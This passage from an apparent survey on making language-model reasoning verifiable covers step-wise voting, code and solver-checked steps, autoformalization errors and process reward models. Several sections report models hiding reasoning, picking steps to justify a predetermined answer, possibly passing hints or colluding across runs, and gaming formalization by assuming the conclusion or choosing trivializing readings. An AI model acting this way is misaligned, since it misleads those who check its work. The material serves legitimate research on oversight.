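Reppert and colleagues also worked on the harder question of how well participants in each arm of a trial had kept to the treatment. Elicit's method at the time got 53% of 135 arms right. In 51 cases, it wrongly reported that the paper didn't mention the subject, and in all 51 the finding step had selected the wrong paragraph. Given the right paragraphs, the same answering step scored 77%. Ought therefore improved the finding step first, which raised the score to 61%. A change to the answering step then raised it to 70%.

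Adding steps didn't always help. When the developers added a step after the improved finding step to discard redundant paragraphs, accuracy fell from 61% to 54%.

### A vote on each of a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as finely as possible. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

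The MAKER system uses a separate model call for each move. Each prompt gives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and software passes both to the next call.

A single wrong move would spoil the run, and over a million moves even a very reliable model will make some. MAKER therefore samples several answers to each step and holds a vote, under a rule called first-to-ahead-by-*k*. Sampling continues until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, and take the worst case, in which all the wrong samples agree with each other. The right answer then wins the step with probability

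*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is *P*ˢ. If *p* is 99.9%, a required lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect million-step run. A lead of three gives about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong answer in one sample doesn't make the same wrong answer more likely in the next. To make errors less correlated, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both tend to accompany confused reasoning. Discarding these replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

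MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model not trained to reason at length, with a required lead of three votes. One step needed 18 votes. The incorrect answers came from samples that read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

Voting suits this task because its steps are known in advance. The strategy allows exactly one correct move from each position, so software can count votes by checking whether answers match. The researchers also knew every correct answer, which let them measure *p* on a sample of steps and choose the model and the lead before paying for the full run. Voting also works better with one move per call, because two samples of a longer series would rarely match in full, and the cost would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

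Few questions have these properties. For example, two sound judgements on whether a placebo was convincing could be worded quite differently, and nobody can list the steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues present their result as evidence only about execution (carrying out a plan), not insight (coming up with one).

Voting also shows little about why the model chose a step. Each sample includes a few hundred tokens of reasoning, but the vote compares only the moves and positions. A clear majority means that the model consistently gives that answer. In the Towers of Hanoi, an inspector can check the move against the rules, but for a question without such rules, the majority would be the only evidence for the answer.

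### When the model is consistently wrong

The same voting rule also failed on a puzzle with far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of *n* coloured pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when *n* is 13. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the strategy and had them make one move per call. The models were almost never wrong on most steps, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. When *p* is below one half, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

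OpenAI's o4-mini, with voting, solved the puzzle in 76% of runs when *n* was 11, 16% when it was 12 and none when it was 13. Larger puzzles weren't always harder. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in all runs at size 14, none at 15 and 96% at 16, because the size-15 puzzle contained positions that the model consistently got wrong. Different models mostly failed on different steps, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help.

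Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when a step looks hard. If all the sampled answers agree, the software accepts the move. If they differ, the model plays eight moves ahead, starting from the current position or the one before it, and each of these longer runs counts as a vote on the disputed move. Looking ahead helps because a bad move can lead to a contradiction that the model detects and corrects. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate to 76% at size 13 and GPT-5.2's to 100% at size 15.

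The remedy makes the steps somewhat less isolated, since each vote on a hard step comes from reasoning that covers several moves. It also does not help when every sample gives the same wrong move.

### Hidden reasoning inside a part

Even when the parts are answered separately, answering each one still involves computation that nobody reads. In Selection-Inference, for example, the selection run receives the question, so it could compute an answer internally and then select facts that lead to it. Every recorded inference would be valid, and together they would cause the answer, but the record would not show why those facts were selected.

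Ought replied to this kind of worry by arguing that when each part does less unreadable computation, it is easier to know what the part does and harder for a model to hide extensive knowledge. Ought claimed only that this would help at the margin. Meyerson and colleagues add that very small steps allow the use of small models, which they consider less risky, and that separate runs have less opportunity to collude, but they didn't test either argument. The swapped-facts experiment is better evidence because it measured how often a system could answer without the recorded facts, and the split system rarely could.

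The parts also need separate training. Creswell and Shanahan trained each component on its own task, never on whether the final answer was correct. Training them together to get the final answer right could teach the selection model to pass hints through its choice of facts.

### Slanted sub-questions

Bias can still enter through the sub-questions, even when each is answered in isolation. If the model responds to "I doubt it" by asking only for passages that suggest there was no placebo, every sub-answer may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that isolation protects a sub-answer only if the sub-question doesn't carry the bias.

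An honest mistake in the plan can do similar damage. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs, and compares it with a version that can only keep splitting a problem into smaller ones. On one problem, most of the intermediate results depended on an early choice of curve. The split-only version chose a curve that didn't work and kept splitting the work that depended on it until it gave up. The full system also started with a bad curve, but its coordinator traced two failures back to that choice, replaced the curve, and threw out 22 intermediate results. The system had already proved 19 of them, so checking those one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

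Defenders of factored cognition answer that choosing the sub-questions is a step the system can record and check like any other. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on multiplication, having the model propose several ways to split each problem and using further calls to the model to vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and reached 95% on six-digit ones.

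*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a stricter, mathematical version. A checker may reject any proposed split, including sound ones that are hard to verify, but if it accepts a split, correct answers to the parts must produce the correct answer to the whole. It would therefore accept a slanted set of sub-questions only if the parts still determined the right answer. A developer could write such a checker for multiplication from the rules of arithmetic, but it is much less clear how to write one for deciding whether a placebo was convincing.

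### Accuracy lost in the split

In experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, answering sub-questions in separate runs lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and asked it again in much the same form. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding that even when models answered every sub-question correctly, they got the original question wrong about 40% of the time.

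How much a split hurts performance depends partly on what has to pass between the parts. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) includes a simulated household task in which one agent finds an object and another moves it. A note such as "egg 2, found at countertop 1" contains almost everything the second agent needs. In a shopping task, the first agent has to summarise products, prices and options, and the second can't consider any detail that the summary leaves out.

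Radhakrishnan and colleagues only prompted models to split questions, and they think that training models to do so might remove the loss in accuracy. On some tasks splitting already improves accuracy, as it did for the small model in Selection-Inference. Pushkin and Abbé found that one move per call generally worked better than longer runs on their puzzles, except that GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could decide how many moves to make before starting afresh.

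## Writing each step in code or formal logic

With factored cognition, a language model still carries out every step, and somebody has to judge whether it did so correctly. Software can do much of both jobs if the model writes its steps as code, logical formulas or moves in a proof.

### Letting an interpreter compute the answer

An early design of this kind comes from Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model first translates the question into plain-language sub-questions, each with code that answers it. The code can be in Python, in Datalog (a language of facts and rules) or in a language for planning problems. An interpreter or planner then runs the code, and its output is the answer. For the problem about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, the model might write:

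```
# How long did the crosswords take?
crosswords = 3 * 10
# How long did the sudokus take?
sudokus = 8 * 5
print(crosswords + sudokus)
```

The interpreter prints 70. If someone changes `8 * 5` to `8 * 6`, it prints 78. A model that writes an ordinary trace can give an answer that doesn't depend on the steps it wrote, but an interpreter always computes its output from the program, so anyone who reads the program can see which lines affect the answer.

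The method beat ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks, and Lyu and colleagues say it guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. That guarantee covers only the path from the program to the answer, not how the model turned the question into a program. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses logic solvers in a similar way, states that its reasoning is faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. Lyu and colleagues' interpreter also ignores the plain-language sub-questions, so one of them could misdescribe the code below it.

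A program can also leave out the reasoning that matters. Asked whether the azithromycin trial used a placebo, a model could write:

```
used_placebo = True
print("Yes" if used_placebo else "No")
```

This program does cause the answer, but the model made the only important judgement before it wrote the first line.

### Checking each step with a solver

A logic solver can catch a bare assertion like this one, because it tests whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, use a solver to check each step before the model writes the next. Earlier systems, such as *VeriCoT* (2025), checked the steps only after the model had finished. LogicTrack works on problems that give some premises and ask whether a claim follows from them:

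1. The model reads the premises, the claim and the steps so far, then writes one new step. The step lists the premises and earlier conclusions it uses, any background assumption it needs (such as "a father is a parent"), and a new conclusion.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, translates the step into SMT-LIB, a language that logic solvers can read. If the result has a syntax error, it tries again.
3. A solver called Z3 takes the translated premises and assumptions, adds the opposite of the conclusion, and looks for a situation in which all of these are true. If there is none, the conclusion follows.
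4. Software scores the step. If the score is high enough, the conclusion joins the store that later steps can use. If not, the model gets a short description of the problem and tries again.

The score is

score = λ · *F* + (1 − λ) · *V*

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. *F* is 1 if the translated premises really come from the problem, the background assumptions are acceptable and none of these statements contradict each other. Otherwise it is 0. The check for contradictions matters because anything follows from a contradiction. *V* is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if its opposite follows or the translation never becomes readable, and something in between if the solver can't settle the matter. A step passes if it scores at least 0.8 and the average over all steps is at least 0.5.

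One of the test puzzles uses invented words so that a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. Alex is a tumpus, every tumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a dumpus, every dumpus is a zumpus, and every zumpus is a yumpus. No yumpus is cold. Is Alex cold?

Suppose that after three steps the store contains "Alex is a zumpus", and the model now writes that Alex is not cold because zumpuses are dull. The translation is:

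- zumpus(Alex)
- for every *x*, zumpus(*x*) → dull(*x*)
- conclusion: not cold(Alex)

Z3 adds the opposite, cold(Alex), and finds a situation that fits, in which Alex is a dull, cold zumpus, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Its opposite doesn't follow either, so the step gets partial credit. If the total is below 0.8, the model tries again and writes that Alex is a yumpus, because every zumpus is one. This time Z3 adds "Alex is not a yumpus" and finds no situation that fits, so the conclusion goes into the store. The next step combines it with "no yumpus is cold" and answers the question.

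If the model had listed "dull things are never cold" as a background assumption in its first attempt, the conclusion would have followed and Z3 would have accepted it. Only the check on assumptions could then have stopped the step. GPT-4o-mini does that check, with instructions to flag only direct and unambiguous conflicts with the premises.

Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight sets of problems, including logic puzzles, science questions and tax law. These are the averages for four of the models, first with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and then with LogicTrack:

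| Model | Correct answers | Correct, with every step verified | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% | 37.3% → 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% | 38.3% → 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% | 62.7% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% |

The share of verified steps rose much more than accuracy did, partly because LogicTrack keeps generating steps until one satisfies the same translator and solver used to measure that share. On one set of reading-comprehension problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62% to 55% even though its share of unverified steps also fell, from 46% to 16%.

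Some unverified steps remain in LogicTrack because, when every retry at a step fails, the software accepts the highest-scoring attempt so that the run can continue. Later steps can then build on it. Lyu and colleagues' interpreter produces the final answer, but in LogicTrack the model, rather than the solver, states it after the last step, so nothing forces the answer to depend on the verified conclusions.

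### Choosing moves from a fixed list

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) proves elementary theorems about induction, inequalities and divisibility without having the model write any of the steps. It takes each problem as a list of integers rather than an English sentence. At each step, a small model with 135 million parameters chooses one of 194 operators and the values to use with it. A symbolic engine then does the arithmetic exactly and returns the new state of the problem.

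When the model chooses to stop, a compiler uses templates to turn the sequence of operators into a proof. Lean, a proof assistant, then checks the result. (A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys formal rules.)

In one problem, the system had to prove that

*v*² + 2*u*² + 2*w*² + *z*² − 2*yv* + *y*² + 2*x*² + 4*v* − 12*u* − 4*w* − 4*z* − 4*y* − 8*x* + 57 ≥ −7

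The model made six decisions. After all terms were moved to the left-hand side, the first five decisions removed (*y* − *v* − 2)², 2(*w* − 1)², 2(*u* − 3)², (*z* − 2)² and 2(*x* − 2)², leaving 28. The sixth classified this remainder so that the compiler could select the right ending for the proof. Squares are never negative, so the left-hand side is always at least 28 and the inequality holds.

SCOPE made an average of 6.12 decisions per problem and proved 191 of 218 test problems. An earlier version, in which the model wrote out the proof itself, proved none of them. Zhou and Li attribute this failure to errors compounding over a long proof. On a separate sample, the model got about 79% of the numbers right, and proofs contained an average of 14.9 numbers. If the errors are independent, that gives roughly a 3% chance of a correct proof. The test problems came from Zhou and Li's own generators,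 so the success rate applies to a narrow kind of problem.

The system records every decision, including the probability the model gave to each operator, the values it chose and the engine's result. Zhou and Li contrast this with chain of thought, where a written explanation can differ from the model's actual reasons. In SCOPE, they write, "what we observe here is the decision itself". The engine executes the chosen operator and the compiler builds the proof from the same sequence, so an inspector doesn't have to trust the model's account of what it did.

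The claim holds for what the model decided, but the record doesn't show why. In Zhou and Li's own debugging, for example, an earlier version that already used the compiler failed on 101 problems. The record showed that the first error always came at the last step, and that in 55 cases the model had given its wrong choice a probability of at least 0.9.

Zhou and Li needed an experiment to find the cause. They suspected that the model was receiving the remainder from one step too early. When they retrained it with the current remainder, the number of proofs rose from 117 to 191. Each decision also depends on vectors from the network that represent earlier steps. Researchers can read the numbers in these vectors, but the numbers don't come with an explanation of the choice.

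The same limit applies to LogicTrack, because many different conclusions follow from any set of premises. In a puzzle about whether Sally is bitter, a model trained on LogicTrack's records first concluded that she is not opaque, which follows from the premises but has nothing to do with the question. As in Selection-Inference, a model could also choose an answer first and then pick valid steps that lead to it, and each step would pass the solver's check.

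### When the formula misstates the sentence

SCOPE's input is already formal, so it avoids a large problem for systems that start from English. Those systems have to translate the English into code or logic, and a solver checks only the translated version, so it can miss translation errors.

There is often no single correct translation. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, use the sentence "Every student passed some exam". Two of the possible versions are:

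- ∀*x* (Student(*x*) → ∃*y* (Exam(*y*) ∧ Passed(*x*, *y*)))
- ∀*x* (Student(*x*) → PassedSomeExam(*x*))

The first means that for every student there is an exam which that student passed. The second turns "passed some exam" into a single property. Both are defensible, but the second can't be used to reason about which exam a student passed. A symbol's name doesn't fix its meaning either. Replacing "Exam" with "P1" throughout wouldn't change the solver's results. Brunello and colleagues add that wrong formulas can still produce the right verdict, so a correct final answer doesn't show that the translation was right.

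Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems made mistakes when translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced a statement that Lean accepted as well formed in 87.2% of cases. Two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 translations as faithful to the original. Human reviewers then examined the 67 statements that Lean had accepted but the judges had rejected. A majority of the reviewers found 54 of these to be mistranslations, about 27% of everything Lean had accepted.

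One of these statements, from a textbook, was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. It relies on an unstated assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false even though the English statement is true.

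Giving the agent access to Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements the judges rejected. When a model revises a statement until Lean accepts it, the revisions can change the statement's meaning.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools, produced well-formed statements in 94.3% and 96.0% of cases. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these, but two other AI systems reviewed the rejections and found only four mistranslations, one by Astra (0.5% of its well-formed statements) and three by Opus (1.4%). The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the statements GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, and Astra and Opus may both have seen the textbooks in training.

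### Translating a mistaken step

Textbook statements are nearly all true, so they rarely test whether translation preserves the errors a step checker is meant to catch. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on both correct and incorrect steps. It took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical reasoning and used a language model to insert an error into a copy of each. AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the prover could prove the translation of a step with an inserted error, the translator had silently corrected the error.

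In one case, the original step included the equation 3*ˣ* = 5 and the number 45, which the altered version changed to 51. The translator, Kimina, treated *x* as a real number in the correct version but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumptions were contradictory and the false conclusion became provable.

All four systems trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, generally made them most often. Cornish and colleagues think these corrections are probably a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them much less often. The test can show that a translation is wrong but not that it is right, because a translation can change a step's meaning without changing whether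 the step is true.

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could exploit this gap. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems and found no systematic cheating when a model wrote both together. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt encouraged them to force one.

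The results changed when the model had to finalize its translation before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 added new assumptions at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the model had assumed the conclusion. These additions are easy to detect by comparing the two stages.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never added assumptions, but it made mistakes in translation, which such a comparison can't reveal. In one problem, a premise gave the place where someone had won, while the conclusion was about the event at which they had won. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then chose that reading. Lean accepted the proof. The evidence of the error was in the model's ordinary written reasoning, which a system that kept only the formal steps would have discarded.

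Some published error rates may be too high because of faults in the tests. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) argues that methodological problems in two widely used data sets may have led researchers to misjudge how well models handle logic. Kim and colleagues also found contradictory premises in FOLIO, one of those data sets.

### Reasoning with no formal statement

Even in mathematics, some steps contain nothing for a solver to check. Cornish and colleagues set aside 2,298 of the 15,082 steps they extracted, about 15%, because those steps only introduced notation or assigned values.

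A fixed list of operators covers even less. Zhou and Li tried to extend SCOPE to a public library of problems already written in Lean. Even after they added more operators, 84,267 of the 132,378 usable problems didn't match any type that SCOPE's operators handle.

For reasoning in ordinary language, a system can at least report why a check failed. *VeriCoT* sorts failures into three kinds: steps that contradict what the system has already established, steps that lack enough support in the source text, and steps the system can't translate. An inspector would treat these differently, since a step that can't be translated may still be sound.

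The placebo question shows how much of an argument formal logic can leave unchecked. A solver can confirm that if participants can't tell identical bottles apart, and the bottles were identical, then participants couldn't tell which treatment they had. It can't establish whether the liquids tasted the same, or whether a difference in taste would have mattered to participants. A model has to supply those judgements as premises, and a person or another model has to check them.

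## Building a checker that scores each step

A logic solver can't check whether two liquids tasted the same, and people can't read hundreds of steps for every answer. The usual alternative is to train a process reward model, which takes a question and the solution so far and scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. Most of the research is on mathematics, where experts can usually agree on what counts as a mistake.

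### Making the scorer

1. **Divide the trace.** Software marks where each step begins and ends.
2. **Label the steps.** People or a program mark each step in a large set of solutions as correct or incorrect.
3. **Train the scorer.** A language model learns to predict the label at the end of each step.
4. **Combine the scores.** To compare whole solutions, software turns each solution's step scores into one number.

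The first stage, dividing the reasoning into steps, can go wrong. Most developers start a new step at every blank line, but Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that this can cut a piece of code or a long derivation in half. A language model could mark the steps instead, but it may divide the same trace differently each time or change the wording. *Reasoning Jury* starts a new step only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence.

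The two common ways to combine step scores are to multiply them and to take the lowest. A problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows how the choice can matter. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

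Here are two five-step solutions with invented scores:

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice can move any of 5 balls. | 0.99 | Suppose Alice moves red. Other colours work the same way. | 0.90 |
| 2 | Bob can then move any of 6, which makes 30 outcomes. | 0.99 | Bob now has 6 balls. | 0.90 |
| 3 | The bags match only if Bob returns the colour Alice moved. | 0.99 | Two of them are red. | 0.90 |
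| 4 | There are 5 colours, so this happens in 5 outcomes. | 0.70 | The bags match only if Bob returns a red ball. | 0.90 |
| 5 | The chance is 5/30, or 1/6. | 0.99 | The chance is 2/6, or 1/3. | 0.90 |
| **Product** | | **0.67** | | **0.59** |
| **Minimum** | | **0.70** | | **0.90** |

Solution A ranks higher by the product, and B ranks higher by the minimum. B is correct because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved, so 10 of the 30 outcomes match. If the wrong solution had been the one with a small doubt at every step, ranking by the product would have been the better method.

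Multiplying the step scores treats each one as the probability that a step is correct if the earlier ones are, so small doubts accumulate. It also penalises longer solutions, since ten steps scored at 0.90 each give a product of 0.35. Taking the minimum uses only the lowest step score. The two methods performed almost equally well in the main test by Lightman and colleagues, where the product picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%.

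Some checkers estimate the chance that a solution will eventually succeed. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last step's score from one of these checkers. A system that pauses the model at each step doesn't need to combine scores, because it can use each one as it arrives.

### Labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* was OpenAI's follow-up to the study by Uesato and colleagues, which had found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels.

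A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled each step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The labellers could see the correct final answer, and they stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI hired only people who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. The training set had about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

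Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest version of the checker. The checker must have missed at least one mistake in each, so labeling their steps was likely to improve it. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

For the final test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the checker picked the one with the highest product for each, which gave the 78.2% result. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the checker picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time. A checker trained only on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer gave 61.3%.

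The two checkers were trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of process versus outcome supervision. OpenAI controlled for this by training small checkers on identical solutions, with its large checker supplying the labels instead of humans. Checkers trained on step labels made better choices than those trained on outcome labels at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues think this is because a step label shows where the mistake is, which a checker trained on outcomes has to infer.

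The checker could still miss errors. Solution A is shortened from one that OpenAI's model wrote, and the checker failed to catch the mistake in the count. All these results measure how often a checker picks a correct answer, not whether the steps it approved led the model to that answer.

### Labels from repeated completion

Human labels take a long time to produce, especially for hard problems. To build the benchmark *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad problems. The labeling took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

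A cheaper method needs only the correct final answer. Software stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer is right. If six of eight completions are right, the step's label is 0.75. This label is called a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning a probability estimated by random sampling.

The label measures the chance of success from that point, not whether the step is correct. A model might correct the miscount in Solution A, which would give a wrong step a high label. It might also fail often after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard. Pandit and colleagues make this criticism of process reward models in general.

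The estimates are also noisy. Math-Shepherd, an early checker of this kind, used eight completions per step, which gives a standard error of about 18 percentage points if the true chance of success is 50%. It also used one model to write the solutions and another to complete them. Du and colleagues point out that the chance of success from a given step may differ between the two models.

### Labels from a proof checker

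Repeated completion doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from the proof assistant Lean. A model writes each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. The researchers don't show the model whether Lean accepts a step, because it would then fix its mistakes and they would lose the errors they want to label.

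Steps are labelled correct until the first one that Lean rejects, and that step and all later ones are labelled incorrect. A second model tries to remove cases where the mathematics was sound and only the Lean code was faulty. The final set has 152,005 steps, all labelled without human involvement.

The labels contain many errors. In an early check, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 47 proofs labeled "incorrect" and found a mistake in only 27. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that were most often false alarms, but in the two most common kinds they kept, Opus 5 still judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound.

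These labels were still useful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same way, one on Lean labels and one on OpenAI's human labels. The copy trained on Lean labels did better on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify. It did worse on ProcessBench, where a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid.

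### Checkers that reason before they score

An ordinary process reward model scores a step immediately, while newer ones first write an analysis of the step. According to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), ThinkPRM, one of the newer models, needs far fewer step labels than ordinary ones.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, list scores for many checkers on ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a solution, or a statement that there isn't one. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that approves everything gets zero. These three checkers each have about 7 billion parameters:

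| Checker | How it learned or works | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Labels from repeated completion | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | OpenAI's human labels | 56.5 |
| GenPRM | Reasons before it scores | 74.3 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the checkers also differ in their underlying models and training.

It is still unclear whether developers can do without step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a checker trained on a language model's own judgements, with no step labels from people. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a checker trained on automatically generated labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

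Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, label each reasoning step using a model's internal computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". A step gets a higher label if the router gives its chosen experts a high probability, particularly at the start of the step, and if that probability varies little from token to token. Measured by how much it helped models correct their answers, a checker trained on these labels matched or beat two other automatic methods in all 30 comparisons. The label reflects something about the computation behind a step, but it amounts to a measure of confidence and doesn't identify what the model relied on.

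### Current scores

Specialised checkers do much worse on hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

General-purpose models do much better, even without special training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four of them, along with their own small checkers:

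| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Grading olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| 4B model, human labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| 4B model, Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |

The last two columns give the average of accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones. They measure only whether the checker judged the whole solution correctly, which is easier than finding the mistake. In the original Hard2Verify tests, GPT-5 scored 89.7 on judging whether a solution contained an error but 70.6 on identifying the first wrong step. On PRMBench, where a language model inserted errors into correct solutions, none of the four large models in the table found the first error in more than 49% of cases.

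A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) grades models on their explanation of what is wrong with a proof as well as on the verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 65.1. Models scored substantially higher when graded on the verdict alone.

Combining several judgements makes a checker more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, missed more than a third of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, review each solution separately and combined their findings. Each copy alone was less accurate than Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but together they beat all three by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus.

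Most of these tests give the checker a finished solution. A checker that has to approve a step before the model writes the next one must judge it without the later steps, which can lower its score considerably. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the later steps from their checker, its ProcessBench score fell from 72.3 to 56.3. One reason is that a step that looks like a mistake may be a detour that proves useful later. The loss on PRMBench was only 1.3 points, so its size depends heavily on the test.

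A developer can get around this by having the model finish the solution from each candidate step before the checker scores that step. This used 72% more tokens in Zhang and colleagues' search experiment, and it means the model has already reasoned past the step by the time the checker scores it.

Scores are lower outside mathematics. On a benchmark of failed runs by AI agents on tasks such as online shopping, the larger version of Zhang and colleagues' checker found the earliest mistake 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1.

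A high score can also reflect how a step is written. In one experiment, Tiwari and colleagues attributed about 43% of the increase in scores to stylistic shortcuts. They also found that leading open checkers were inconsistent at detecting broken logic. This is especially dangerous when a developer uses the scores as training rewards.

### Which steps mattered

Even a checker that graded every step correctly might not show which steps led to the answer. Du and colleagues tested whether a model can tell this from the text. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the chance of reaching the final answer that the model actually gave:

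importance = *P*(same answer, continuing after the step) − *P*(same answer, continuing from just before it)

This quantity is called the advantage in reinforcement learning. The researchers estimated each chance from 50 completions. In their geometry trace, the step that uncovered the sign error has an importance of 0.42, and the similar-looking earlier step has zero importance.

With fifty completions, a single before-and-after comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take nearly 400 completions. Du and colleagues therefore pooled results from neighbouring steps where the chance stayed level. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the chance by more than 10 points.

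Most of the study used 180 maths problems and three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps the smallest model wrote in its ordinary mode. When that model reasoned at length, the correct answer was the likely outcome from the first step to the last in 61% of responses, up from 24%. Most of the benefit therefore came from problems that the model was already likely to solve when it began.

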